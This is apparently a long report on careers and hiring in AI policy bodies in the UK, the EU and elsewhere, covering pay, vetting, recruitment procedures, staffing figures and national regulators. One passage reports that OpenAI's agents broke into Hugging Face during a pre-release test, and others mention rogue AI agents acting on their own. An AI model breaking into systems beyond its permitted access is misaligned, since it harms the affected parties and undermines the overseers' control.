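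The obvious new employer for policy staff is the AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and its job is to transform public services and promote growth, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). A member might spend a year persuading hospitals to adopt AI and never work on a dangerous model. But the taskforce directs the government's whole AI strategy, and the same office is responsible for AISI, so some of its staff will have to deal with risk. The government cites the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, which mixed officials with people from industry, as a model, so the AI Taskforce may well recruit outsiders too.

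The Fast Stream, the civil service's main graduate programme, is a slower way in. Applicants generally need at least a lower second-class degree and go through online tests and an assessment centre. Successful applicants spend about three years in a series of postings, with training alongside. The organisers choose the postings, so a graduate who joins to work on AI may spend the first year on prisons or farm subsidies. Starting pay is well below what the Incubator's engineers earn. The programme suits recent graduates who would be happy with a general career in government, while experienced engineers or lawyers would do better to apply for a specific job.

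### Regulators and security bodies

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. Its employees are not civil servants, so the rule of fair and open competition doesn't apply to them and Ofcom sets its own pay. AI comes into the work when, for example, people use an image generator to make abusive pictures of a real person. Most of this falls outside AI risk policy work, but Ofcom investigators learn how to get information from reluctant technology companies. Few other British jobs teach that skill, and AISI, for example, has no power to demand anything from companies.

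The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, which the 2010 Act exempts from the merit rule. GCHQ normally hires only British citizens and puts them through Developed Vetting. AI is a growing part of the NCSC's work. In October 2026 the AI minister announced that the NCSC, AISI and the culture department would work out how to respond to and contain incidents in which AI agents act on their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also promised to amend a cyber security bill so that serious AI incidents and near misses are reported and properly reviewed. If Parliament passes these changes, someone will have to assess the reports. The Budget later that month gave the NCSC £70 million for a new unit to find weaknesses in the country's networks, and included plans for an AI cyber security centre in Manchester, according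 to Professional Security.

Beaumont moved from GCHQ to AISI and back, so people do cross between the two. He had been GCHQ's chief AI officer and had led an AI research laboratory, according to the UK government's *Interim Director*. But he was a senior official on loan, which is a special case, and GCHQ says little about its junior staff.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI, offers similar technical work without AISI's allowance. In June 2026 it advertised for researchers to join its Offensive Security Unit, which is part of the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research. They would think of ways attackers might use AI, test them in controlled experiments and brief officials on the results. It also advertised for engineers to build the test environments. Both jobs paid £45,505 to £51,465 on two-year contracts.

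| Job advertised in 2026 | Salary | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute, offensive security | £45,505–£51,465 | AI-enabled cyber attacks |
| Incubator for AI, recruiter | £47,355–£52,090 | Hiring |
| Justice AI Unit, grade 6 | £71,381–£85,257 | AI for the justice system |
| Incubator for AI, senior engineer | £56,850–£88,670 | Tools for public services |
| Incubator for AI, lead engineer | £77,425–£105,460 | Tools for public services |
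| AISI, security research engineer | £85,000–£135,000 | AI security research |

AISI's lowest salary for security engineers is 65% higher than the highest salary at the Turing. Even the Incubator's recruiter earns slightly more than the Turing's security researchers. Yet the Turing has the strictest vetting of these employers. Its applicants must be eligible for Developed Vetting, whereas AISI's engineers needed only Security Check clearance. Applicants to the Turing must also state in their cover letter their nationality at birth, town of birth and where they have lived for the past ten years. The government partners can turn people down because of a former nationality or connections abroad, so a naturalised British citizen may be ineligible.

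The Turing is flexible in other ways. A cyber security certificate or practical experience can replace a degree, applicants don't need deep knowledge of machine learning, and staff have to be in the office only about four days a month. The job could suit someone early in a security career who expects Developed Vetting to lead to better-paid work later. Experienced specialists would take a large pay cut. The adverts don't show how many people applied or whether the Turing filled the posts.

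AISI pays more than the Turing because it has the money and political backing for an allowance that can double a researcher's salary. Hiring rules don't explain the gap, since the Turing is not a government department and never needed the Civil Service Commission's permission to appoint people as it liked. An exemption from open competition would speed up hiring elsewhere in government, but it wouldn't by itself make salaries competitive.

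### New bodies in the October 2026 Budget

The largest of the new bodies is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It gets £100 million of the £165 million the government set aside for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The government describes it in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* as an independent non-profit organisation that will attract researchers from industry and universities "similar to the AI Security Institute". The description doesn't include headcount, salaries or recruitment dates, and leaves the details of a scientific advisory committee for later.

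An independent non-profit would presumably employ its own staff rather than civil servants, so it could hire foreign scientists and set its own salaries without the Civil Service Commission's permission. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes a government strategy of forming institutions outside existing departments. However, outsiders may find it harder to check how such a body chooses people, since the Commission wouldn't audit its appointments.

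OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised the lab up to £200 million in computing power, credits for using their models, access and technical support. None of that pays salaries, so the lab will have to use its public money and any philanthropic donations to recruit people who understand both biology and machine learning.

The National Agentic Security Unit will have £40 million to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, Professional Security reported. The unit has the clearest connection to AI risk of all the new bodies, and it will need people who can work out from computer logs what an agent did and how to stop it. Nobody has yet explained where the unit will sit or how it will hire, but it may draw on the NCSC and AISI, which were already planning a joint response to such incidents. The industry body techUK counted more than £415 million for AI security in its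 *Budget Bytes* (2026), but the four items it listed add up to exactly £415 million without the unit, so the £40 million could be additional or could come out of one of those items.

The AI Economics Institute, which the government is still setting up, gets another £23 million to study AI's effects on the economy. It will probably want economists and statisticians more than security specialists. Most of its work, such as measuring how AI changes employment, would not be AI risk policy.

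## How does the EU AI Office hire, and why has it been slow?

When the European Commission announced the AI Office on 29 May 2024, it planned to employ 140 people, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit, Euronews (2024) reported. The others presumably came from the AI unit that the Commission restructured to create the Office. The Office took about two years to pass 140 staff. Its AI Safety unit had no permanent head until January 2026, and the post of lead scientific adviser stayed empty until summer 2026.

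Many of the newcomers are contract agents. The Commission's call for about 40 more, which closed on 8 September 2026, shows how the Office chooses people.

### The 2026 call, step by step

The European Commission invited applications under four profiles. Technology specialists develop tests for general-purpose AI models, carry out evaluations and join the teams that investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. Legal officers work in the same teams and help to write guidelines and secondary legislation. Operations specialists keep track of the Office's dealings with each AI company, prepare briefings and watch for missed deadlines. Paralegals do legal research and manage the case files. They belong to function group III, while the other three profiles belong to function group IV, the highest of the four bands of contract agent.

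The technology profile covers ten kinds of specialist, including experts in AI safety, security, computer chips, auditing and forecasting. A social scientist who runs experiments on how AI affects society would apply under the same profile as an engineer who has trained large language models. Applicants who qualify for several profiles should choose the one that interests them most. The Commission later decides the exact job and unit, usually AI Safety (A.3) or Regulation and Compliance (A.2).

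Applicants to the AI Office have to register twice. They register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) through CAST, its permanently open selection procedure for contract agents, and they also fill in the AI Office's own online form, which asks for a CV and a motivation letter. Recruiters can choose only from people in the EPSO database, so they can't select someone who has completed only the AI Office's form. An applicant who registers only with EPSO joins a general pool of candidates, and the AI Office doesn't know that they are interested.

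Each time a job opens, recruiters search the forms for the best matches. They may invite candidates to computer-based multiple-choice tests, an interview, or both. Candidates must pass the tests before the Commission can employ them, but under this procedure they can't take the tests until recruiters invite them.

Applicants whom recruiters don't pick may hear nothing. In a July notice for an administrative assistant in unit A.2, the European Commission (2026) said it would notify only those chosen for interview because it expected many applications. The Commission keeps the forms of unsuccessful applicants to the September call for ten years.

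For the assistant's job, a panel interviews candidates in English and possibly in a second official language. The person it chooses must then prove their qualifications and pass a medical check. The technical and legal jobs probably follow much the same steps. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply to them, and could affect someone who still owns shares in an AI company. The Commission doesn't have to offer a job to anyone who passes the tests and interviews well.

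Staff in function group III spend the first nine months of their initial one-year contract on probation. A paralegal who starts on 1 April 2027 would finish probation at the end of December and need an extension by the end of March 2028. The six years would end at the end of March 2033, and the paralegal would have to leave or find another kind of contract by then.

### Pay

In autumn 2025 Transformer reported that the Office's recent job adverts offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, roughly €46,000 to €101,000 at the article's exchange rate. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP) who had a key role in the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in any EU country and almost any other sector, but don't compete with what AI experts can earn. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blamed the rigid pay scales, which leave little room to tempt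 someone away from a company.

The Commission sets a recruit's grade, and the step within that grade, according to previous experience. Grade and step determine the basic salary, to which the Commission adds allowances for families and for people who have moved to Belgium. An engineer and a lawyer with the same grade, step and family circumstances earn the same, even if Google has offered the engineer several times as much. AISI's technical allowance is meant to solve this problem, but the Commission's notices include no equivalent.

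EU staff pay a tax to the institutions instead of national income tax on their salaries, and Transformer described their tax obligations as minimal. Comparing salaries before tax therefore exaggerates the Office's disadvantage against AISI. The tax difference is tiny, though, compared with the packages at the leading AI companies.

### Citizenship and the balance of nationalities

Applicants under the September call had to be EU citizens. Siddhi Pal, who researches AI policy at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that very few Europeans would have the right skills even if the Office could hire more people. She said many of them have moved to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer European centres of AI research such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. Baneth similarly said the Office needs people who have a rare specialism, hold European citizenship and are willing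 to live in Brussels.

Since Brexit, the citizenship rule has also excluded British researchers who do not hold EU citizenship, including those at AISI. But AISI can hire EU citizens for most of its technical jobs.

The rule has exceptions, but using them can be politically difficult. In 2023 the Commission appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief economist for competition, a post that would have given her a say in sanctions on American technology companies. The Commission defended the choice by pointing out that EU rules let the institutions employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). Scott Morton withdrew after criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and others. Her case could make managers at the AI Office wary of hiring American safety researchers.

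The Commission also likes its staff to come from all 27 member states. Transformer reported that this preference had slowed the Office's recruitment and shrunk the pool of candidates. Baneth suspected "an implicit political desire" for a diverse staff, but didn't think there was any "hard-coded requirement".

The job notice for the assistant supports his claim that there is no formal quota. In it, the Commission encourages applications from 14 countries whose citizens are underrepresented on its staff, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but promises to recruit strictly on merit and reserves no jobs for any nationality. The list covers more than half of the member states, so it can't narrow the field by much. An informal preference could still delay a decision between two good candidates or lead recruiters to look for a third. But Transformer gave no example of someone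 who lost a job this way, and the evidence for this obstacle is weaker than the evidence for pay or citizenship.

### Months of procedure and uncertain budgets

Hiring at the AI Office takes several months, according to Transformer. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, said that some potential recruits had taken other jobs while they waited. His organisation wants strict enforcement of the AI Act and, as the article disclosed, funds Transformer's publisher. His account is still plausible, because the people the Office most wants can usually choose between several employers.

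The 2026 call is no faster. Applicants had to apply by early September for jobs that start in January 2027 at the earliest, and anyone hired at the end of that year will have waited more than 15 months. The stored forms should save time once a job is vacant, since recruiters don't have to advertise again, but by then some of the best-suited applicants will have found work elsewhere.

The Office also seems to have been short of people to run the recruitment. In July, unit A.2 was looking for an administrative assistant who might spend much of their time screening applications, arranging interviews and keeping in touch with candidates for enforcement jobs. Applications for that post closed on 17 August, three weeks before the main call closed, so the assistant probably arrived too late to help with the early stages of the main call.

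Funding is another source of delay. The 40 posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its next long-term spending plan, for 2028 to 2034, so the Commission may postpone or reallocate them once the negotiations end. Contract agents don't occupy posts on the official list attached to the EU budget, so the Commission can employ them without creating permanent positions, but it still has to fund their salaries. Most of a six-year contract that starts in 2027 would fall under the new spending plan.

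A researcher with a secure job therefore has to weigh leaving it for a one-year contract that depends on a budget negotiation. Jimmy Farrell, an EU AI policy expert at the think tank Pour Demain, argued that the Commission needs competitive salaries, secure contracts and direct channels of communication as well as extra funds, according to the Croatian news site tportal, which drew on Politico's reporting. The Commission could probably offer longer first contracts more easily than higher pay, because its rules already allow contracts totalling six years.

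### Staff numbers from 2024 to 2026

The published headcounts seem to conflict mainly because some cover the whole AI Office and others only one or two of its six units. Kroet reported in May 2025 that the Office had 100 staff and planned to have 140 by the end of the year. Transformer reported that by autumn the Office had more than 125 and hoped to recruit another 35 by December.

It apparently missed that target. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the Polish MEP Piotr Müller that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI Safety unit. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Müller had asked whether the EU had enough technical staff to enforce its rules after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. The older figure still on the European Commission's website in May was probably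 out of date.

The figures from late July and August are much smaller. tportal counted 37 people in the AI Safety unit, and Stan counted 36. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from the Cypriot news site Politis, gives a total of 71 for AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance unit, which leaves 34 or 35 people in Regulation and Compliance. About half of the Office therefore works directly on enforcement, and the other units work on areas such as robotics, innovation and the social benefits of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The New York Times put the AI Safety unit at about 40 people in late September.

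| Date | Figure | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned, about 80 still to recruit | Whole Office | Euronews |
| May 2025 | 100 | Whole Office | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole Office | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole Office | Pisonero Hernández |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | AI Safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | AI Safety unit | Stan |
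| 1 August 2026 | 37 | AI Safety unit | tportal |
| 1 August 2026 | 71 | AI Safety, and Regulation and Compliance | Politis |
| September 2026 | About 40 | AI Safety unit | Uuk |

The AI Safety unit probably did not shrink from over 40 people to 36 within weeks and then grow back. Virkkunen may have included people whom the journalists left out, such as trainees or officials on loan from member states. A few people may also have left over the summer. The differences are small, so "about 40" is a fair description of the unit's size throughout 2026.

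The "additional 38 people" in McNeil's Associated Press report of 31 July were probably the roughly 40 contract agents whom the Commission hoped to hire in 2027, since Politis reported those plans from a Commission briefing at the same time. Alternatively, 38 may have been the size of the AI Safety unit at the time, and the reporter may have mistaken its existing staff for new hires. Either way, adding 38 to the 140 people already at the AI Office would give the wrong total for 2026.

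If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will grow by more than half, to about 111 people. That is still fewer than the 160 that Pour Demain recommended for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### The two posts that stayed empty

Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that by mid-June 2024 the Commission had named the head of the Office and the heads of every unit except AI Safety. Lucilla Sioli, who had run the Commission's work on AI and digital industry, became head of the Office. Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy in the same department, took over the regulatory unit. The Commission could fill those posts quickly because it already employed suitable people. It had no obvious internal candidate for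 head of AI Safety or for lead scientific adviser, and expected to announce those appointments that summer at the earliest.

After both posts had been empty for more than 100 days, the Centre for Future Generations urged the Commission to look beyond its own staff in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. It pointed out that the British institute had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies within three months of its foundation, and that the American institute had recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as its head of AI safety about as quickly.

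Sioli was acting head of the AI Safety unit while the post was vacant. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* on 19 December 2025 that the Commission had chosen Delescluse, and the appointment followed in January 2026, according to tportal. By then the unit had been without a permanent head for about a year and a half. In that time the Commission oversaw the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the rules that the code explains came into force.

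Delescluse is the kind of familiar face the think tank had warned against. He has worked on digital policy for about two decades, including telecommunications, mobile roaming prices and the distribution of EU funds for technology. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience from a Paris university but no direct experience of AI safety. The choice makes more sense if the unit's head mainly manages investigations and gets decisions through the Commission, while a scientist leads the research, as at AISI.

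The AI Office took even longer to find its lead scientific adviser. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked among its own staff. It then advertised the post in November and December 2024. The adviser would lead the Office's scientific work on general-purpose AI models, focusing on testing them together with the AI Safety unit.

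In May 2025 a senior official at the AI Office told Kroet that the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but hadn't yet chosen anyone. The Commission said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. The post was still empty that December, a year after applications closed. A shortage of applicants can't be the whole explanation. The applicants may have lacked the right experience, been the wrong nationality or turned down the salary, but the Commission hasn't publicly explained the delay.

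The AI Office finally announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as Lead Scientific Advisor around 2 August 2026, when enforcement of AI Act rules began. Abate studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, such as autonomous vehicles, so that their designers can show they stay within safe limits. He will support the Office's work on model testing and evaluation, innovation and the adoption of AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* still described him as a professor in its computer science department, so he may be doing both jobs.

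Abate already had a link with the Commission through the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the enforcement of the AI Act. In June 2026 ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, listed him among its members on the panel, where he represented Italy. The Commission had hoped to find a European for the post, and it did, but he worked in Britain. His case fits Pal's observation that many European experts live outside Brussels, and suggests that a part-time or advisory role might attract some who would never move there.

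### Technical hires and departures

Recruitment below the leadership has gone better. The Office hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds, in March and July 2024, according to Transformer. Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the first member of the AI Safety unit. Simon Möller came from Google in Zurich and now leads the unit's work on AI safety. Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI. In her reply to Müller, Virkkunen said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

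Some of these specialists have already left. Wout Schellaert, who had tested the safety of OpenAI's models as an outside contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and had left by August 2026, tportal reported. At least two other people left the Office for AISI in 2025. When Delescluse's appointment became known that December, Bertuzzi mentioned another recent departure that would lead to further changes among the Office's leaders.

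These cases are too few to show how quickly the Office loses people. The Commission doesn't publish the names of its junior staff, so outsiders know only about those who speak at conferences or announce their moves on LinkedIn, and other departures probably go unnoticed. Contract limits will cause more departures later. If the 27 technology specialists hired in 2024 have the same kind of contract as the one in the 2026 call, the first will reach the six-year limit in 2030.

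The Office has to use the same slow procedure to replace everyone who leaves. Losing one person from a unit of about 40 removes a larger share of its expertise than losing one from AISI.

### What the Office has done with the staff it has

On its AI Act information site, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission maintains that the Office had built up the structures and skills it needed before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. By then, the Office had spent a year in technical discussions with the developers of the most advanced models about how they assess and reduce risks. It prefers to check compliance through these talks and uses its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

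The code of practice was finished in summer 2025, after the Office missed its 2 May deadline. An official told Kroet that the delay came from requests to extend the consultations. About 1,000 people took part, and 13 outside experts drafted the code. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta refused. The code shows that the Office can organise a complicated negotiation, but it is weaker evidence of the Office's own technical expertise, because outsiders did much of the writing.

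The first formal requests for information are better evidence. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Virkkunen said on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She then wrote about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported.

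One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The other, sent to companies that hadn't taken part in the earlier talks, covered copyright and training data. Mätzler found the questions less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", and concluded that the Office "has done its homework". He has no obvious reason to flatter a regulator that questions his clients, although his firm earns money helping companies comply.

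The Office continued its work in the autumn. In October the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of its requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. By late November it had asked both companies for more details, including the number of their safety incidents, whether these affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

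Critics want enforcement to go beyond letters. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times blamed limits on staff and budgets, but it also identified a legal problem that hiring won't solve. The AI Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before it releases a model, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

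In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA asked the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations of the models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies tell it about matters such as computing power and test results, since the strictest obligations depend on the companies' own declarations. A few lawyers and specialists can draft a request for information to 30 companies, but the Office has to run its own tests to find out whether the answers are true. It hopes to hire technology specialists who can do this in 2027.

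## How do people enter AI policy work elsewhere in the EU and in other countries?

Officials who pass an EU-wide competition can stay for a whole career, unlike the AI Office's contract agents. Other people reach Brussels as trainees, as assistants to MEPs or on loan from a national government. National regulators and the AI safety institutes of other countries mostly recruit under their own rules.

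### Competitions for permanent officials

EPSO tests candidates and puts the successful ones on a reserve list. According to EPSO's *Data science* (2026), the institutions then interview people from the list and decide whom to hire. Being on the list does not entitle a candidate to a job.

The EU's main competition for graduates, known by its grade as AD 5, reopened in February 2026 after a gap of seven years. Applicants needed EU citizenship, two EU languages and a degree of at least three years, but no work experience, according to The Brussels Times' *The golden gateway* (2026). The list of successful candidates had 1,490 places. In *The EU offers about €6,000 a month and a lifelong job*, Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026) expected 50,000 to 60,000 applicants and a success rate of just under 3%. The actual number of applicants was 174,727, according to EPSO's *AD5 Graduates* (2026). That is 117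 for each place, compared with 82 in 2019. Kiorri and Yilmaz also expected only about 750 people from the list to get permanent posts, which would be one in 233 of those who applied.

The process is also slow. EPSO moved the tests online after technical and legal problems with earlier competitions (Euronews, 2026), then rewrote the procedure in June because of the "unprecedented number of candidates" (EPSO, *Notice amending the notice of open competition*, 2026). The reasoning tests started on 9 November. Candidates who pass will take tests of EU knowledge and digital skills and write an essay in the first half of 2027 (Revy, 2026, in *EPSO news*, a training company's bulletin). The 2019 competition took more than two years from announcement to reserve list, so someone who applied in February 2026 is unlikely to start work before late 2027, and the job may be in agriculture or transport rather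 than AI.

Almost half of the applicants, 79,343, were Italian. Euronews' *EPSO* (2026) pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's hiring rules, which favour underrepresented countries. The Netherlands, one of the countries the Commission wants more staff from, had 2,729 applicants.

Specialists have a better route. EPSO opened a competition for AI and cybersecurity experts on 8 September 2026 and closed it on 13 October, according to its *Apply for the ICT competition (AD8)* (2026). The jobs are at grade AD 8, three grades above the graduate entry level. The AI list has 240 places, six times the number of contract agents the AI Office hopes to hire in 2027. Under the full rules in EPSO's *Προκήρυξη γενικού διαγωνισμού* (2026), the Greek text of the official notice, someone with a five-year degree in a relevant subject, such as computer science or statistics, needs five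 years of relevant experience, and someone with a three-year degree in an unrelated subject needs nine. Other degrees can count as relevant if they focused on AI, and a thesis on AI is enough to prove this.

Candidates take all the tests remotely. The reasoning tests and a 40-minute essay are pass or fail. The ranking depends only on a multiple-choice test on AI, which has 30 questions in 40 minutes and which candidates take in their second language. This format makes it easy to compare many people, but it can't show whether someone could design a test for a dangerous capability or find a fault in a company's safety report. The UK institute tests such skills with coding exercises and technical interviews. In Brussels, the hiring department has to check them later, at interview.

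EPSO may count less experience than applicants expect. Under the general rules in EPSO's *Notice of open competition* (2025), an earlier call for data managers, work counts in full only if more than 75% of the tasks were relevant. If the share was between 25% and 50%, half the time counts. An engineer who spent six years at a bank, with 40% of the work on machine learning, would have three years of relevant experience and be ineligible for the AI list. Unpaid work doesn't normally count.

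| Competition | Places on the list | Experience required | Application period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, any subject (AD 5) | 1,490 | None | February to March 2026 |
| Data management (AD 7) | 238 | 5 to 7 years | November to December 2025 |
| Data science (AD 7) | 184 | Unknown | May to June 2026 |
| Artificial intelligence (AD 8) | 240 | 5 to 9 years | September to October 2026 |
| AI law (AD 7) | Unknown | Unknown | Planned for December 2026 to January 2027 |

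The data science figure comes from a notice by the University of Athens (2026). The AI law competition is the most obvious one for lawyers who want to enforce the AI Act. As of September, EPSO's *Upcoming opportunities* (2026) listed provisional opening and closing dates of 9 December 2026 and 20 January 2027.

Winners of the data management competition start in Luxembourg and can normally move to a job in another city only after four years, so this is a poor way to reach the AI Office's safety unit in Brussels. Any EU institution or agency can recruit from the AI competition's list of winners, and many of them want people to build or run their own software. A winner could therefore spend years improving the Commission's internal chatbots instead of working on policy. The AI competition also can't produce any officials before 2027, since candidates have until 14 January to upload their diplomas.

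### The Commission's traineeship and junior programme

The Commission's paid traineeship, the Blue Book, lasts five months and starts every March and October. Applicants need a degree of at least three years and have to apply at least half a year ahead. The Commission accepts a limited number of trainees from outside the EU, but hardly ever hires staff from outside it. The grant is about a quarter of a new official's basic salary. People who have already worked in an EU institution for more than six weeks can't apply, so a student who first takes a three-month internship with an MEP may become ineligible.

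Trainees have no right to a job afterwards. The Junior Professionals Programme takes a few trainees and some junior Commission staff, and gives them temporary posts in different departments. They can then compete for permanent jobs against colleagues in an internal competition, rather than against 174,727 members of the public.

The number of trainees who have gone on to work on AI is unknown. A traineeship in the AI Office should at least help with a contract agent application, because managers will recognise the name of someone who has already drafted briefings for them. A trainee in another department learns generally how the Commission works, which is useful but helps less directly.

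### Assistants to members of the European Parliament

MEPs choose their own assistants and pay them from a parliamentary allowance. They don't have to hold a competition, so an MEP who needs someone who understands AI can hire that person within weeks. Assistants based in Brussels normally need EU citizenship and two EU languages. Their contracts end with the MEP's term at the latest, in 2029 for the current Parliament. An MEP who loses confidence in an assistant can end the contract sooner.

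This route has led to AI work. Laura Caroli negotiated much of the AI Act's text as assistant to Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who steered it through the Parliament, and then joined a think tank in Washington. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of Axel Voss, also took part in the negotiations and became one of the best-known commentators on the Act. Before the politicians meet, assistants often settle the wording in technical negotiations with officials who have decades more experience.

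But Caroli and Zenner worked for leading MEPs on an unusually large law. Most assistants cover several subjects, and many spend more time on speeches and constituency visits than on legislation. With the AI Act in force, their AI work is more likely to consist of amendments to it and questions to the Commission, such as Piotr Müller's in 2026 about technical staff. An applicant who cares about AI should therefore check which committees an MEP sits on before checking the party's position on AI.

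### Secondment from a national government

Seconded national experts, usually officials of a member state, need at least three years' professional experience, a year with their current employer, and that employer's consent. How long a secondment takes to arrange depends largely on how quickly the employer agrees. A ministry that is short of AI specialists may well refuse, even if the official's application is good.

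The Commission adds a daily allowance to the salary experts receive from their home employer. Experts' pay can therefore vary widely, because a Danish ministry pays far more than a Bulgarian one. The Commission gets experienced people cheaply and without a competition, but it limits what they can do. They assist permanent staff, and they normally can't hold management posts or commit the Commission to anything by themselves.

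Nobody outside the Commission knows how many of the AI Office's staff are on loan. Secondment could suit the Office well, because an inspector from a national regulator already knows how to question a reluctant company. The drawback is that the Office loses an expert's experience when they return home after four years, although a national authority that enforces the same Act can still use it.

### National authorities under the AI Act

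The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, as Mondaq explains. National authorities supervise everything else, including software that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan. The rules for high-risk systems, the heaviest part of this work, don't apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (Matheson, 2026), so governments have a reason to put off hiring.

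By September 2025 Ireland had spread the work among 15 existing regulators and announced a national AI Office to coordinate them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). In May 2026 the office had only a "skeleton staff" and no chief executive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. The president signed the law creating the office on 21 July, less than two weeks before it was due to be running.

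Paul Byrne, the first chief executive of the AI Office of Ireland, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors, and had earlier worked for the regulators of health and social care professionals and of utilities, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). He holds a professional diploma in AI. The government apparently valued experience of running a regulator more than experience of technical research. More of the technical knowledge is on the board, which includes a data science director from the image company Shutterstock and an emeritus professor of computing, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*. Board members serve five-year terms and oversee the office, but don't do its daily work.

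The office will also give the other regulators access to technical experts. If the Central Bank of Ireland investigated a lender's credit-scoring software, its supervisors would know the lender and the financial rules, and could ask the AI Office for someone to examine the model. The 15 regulators therefore won't have to compete for the same few engineers. Most of the people who enforce the Act in Ireland will be existing staff with a new task, so technical applicants should look first at the AI Office, though its headcount is unknown.

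Germany gave the central role to an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency. The agency employs roughly 3,000 people, mostly on energy, telecommunications, post and railways. In 2025 it opened a help desk for companies with questions about the AI Act. It can move experienced lawyers and engineers from its other divisions into AI work, so some of the new jobs may not be open to outside applicants. The number of its staff who work on AI is unknown.

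Spain created a separate agency, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence, by decree in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The early start gave it time to recruit before other authorities did, but it is in A Coruña, in the far north-west, and a specialist who would take a job in Madrid may not want to move there. Spanish state bodies normally fill most posts with career civil servants who have passed a national examination, which makes it hard for a machine learning researcher to join one directly from a company. The number of people the agency employs is unknown.

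### AI safety institutes outside the EU and the United States

The UK institute is unusual in hiring its own large technical staff. Other governments have mostly attached their institutes to bodies that already employed researchers, or paid universities to do some of the work. Japan's figures in this table come from J-AISI's guide to hiring and secondment, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025). Governments announced the other budgets and staff plans when they set up the institutes or their host centres, so these figures are a poor indication of current spending.

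| Country | Host body | Staff or budget | How people join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The federal innovation ministry | C$50 million over five years from 2024; staff unknown | Government jobs, and research grants and projects through CIFAR, a research charity, and the National Research Council |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | 35 staff, of whom 20 full-time, in December 2025; budget unknown | Direct hiring, and secondment from companies and agencies |
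| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre from 2022; staff unknown | University research jobs |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned in 2024; current figure unknown | Research jobs at the host institute |
| Australia | The federal industry department | A$29.9 million announced in 2025; staff unknown | Public service jobs |
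| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Unknown | Projects at universities and research institutes |

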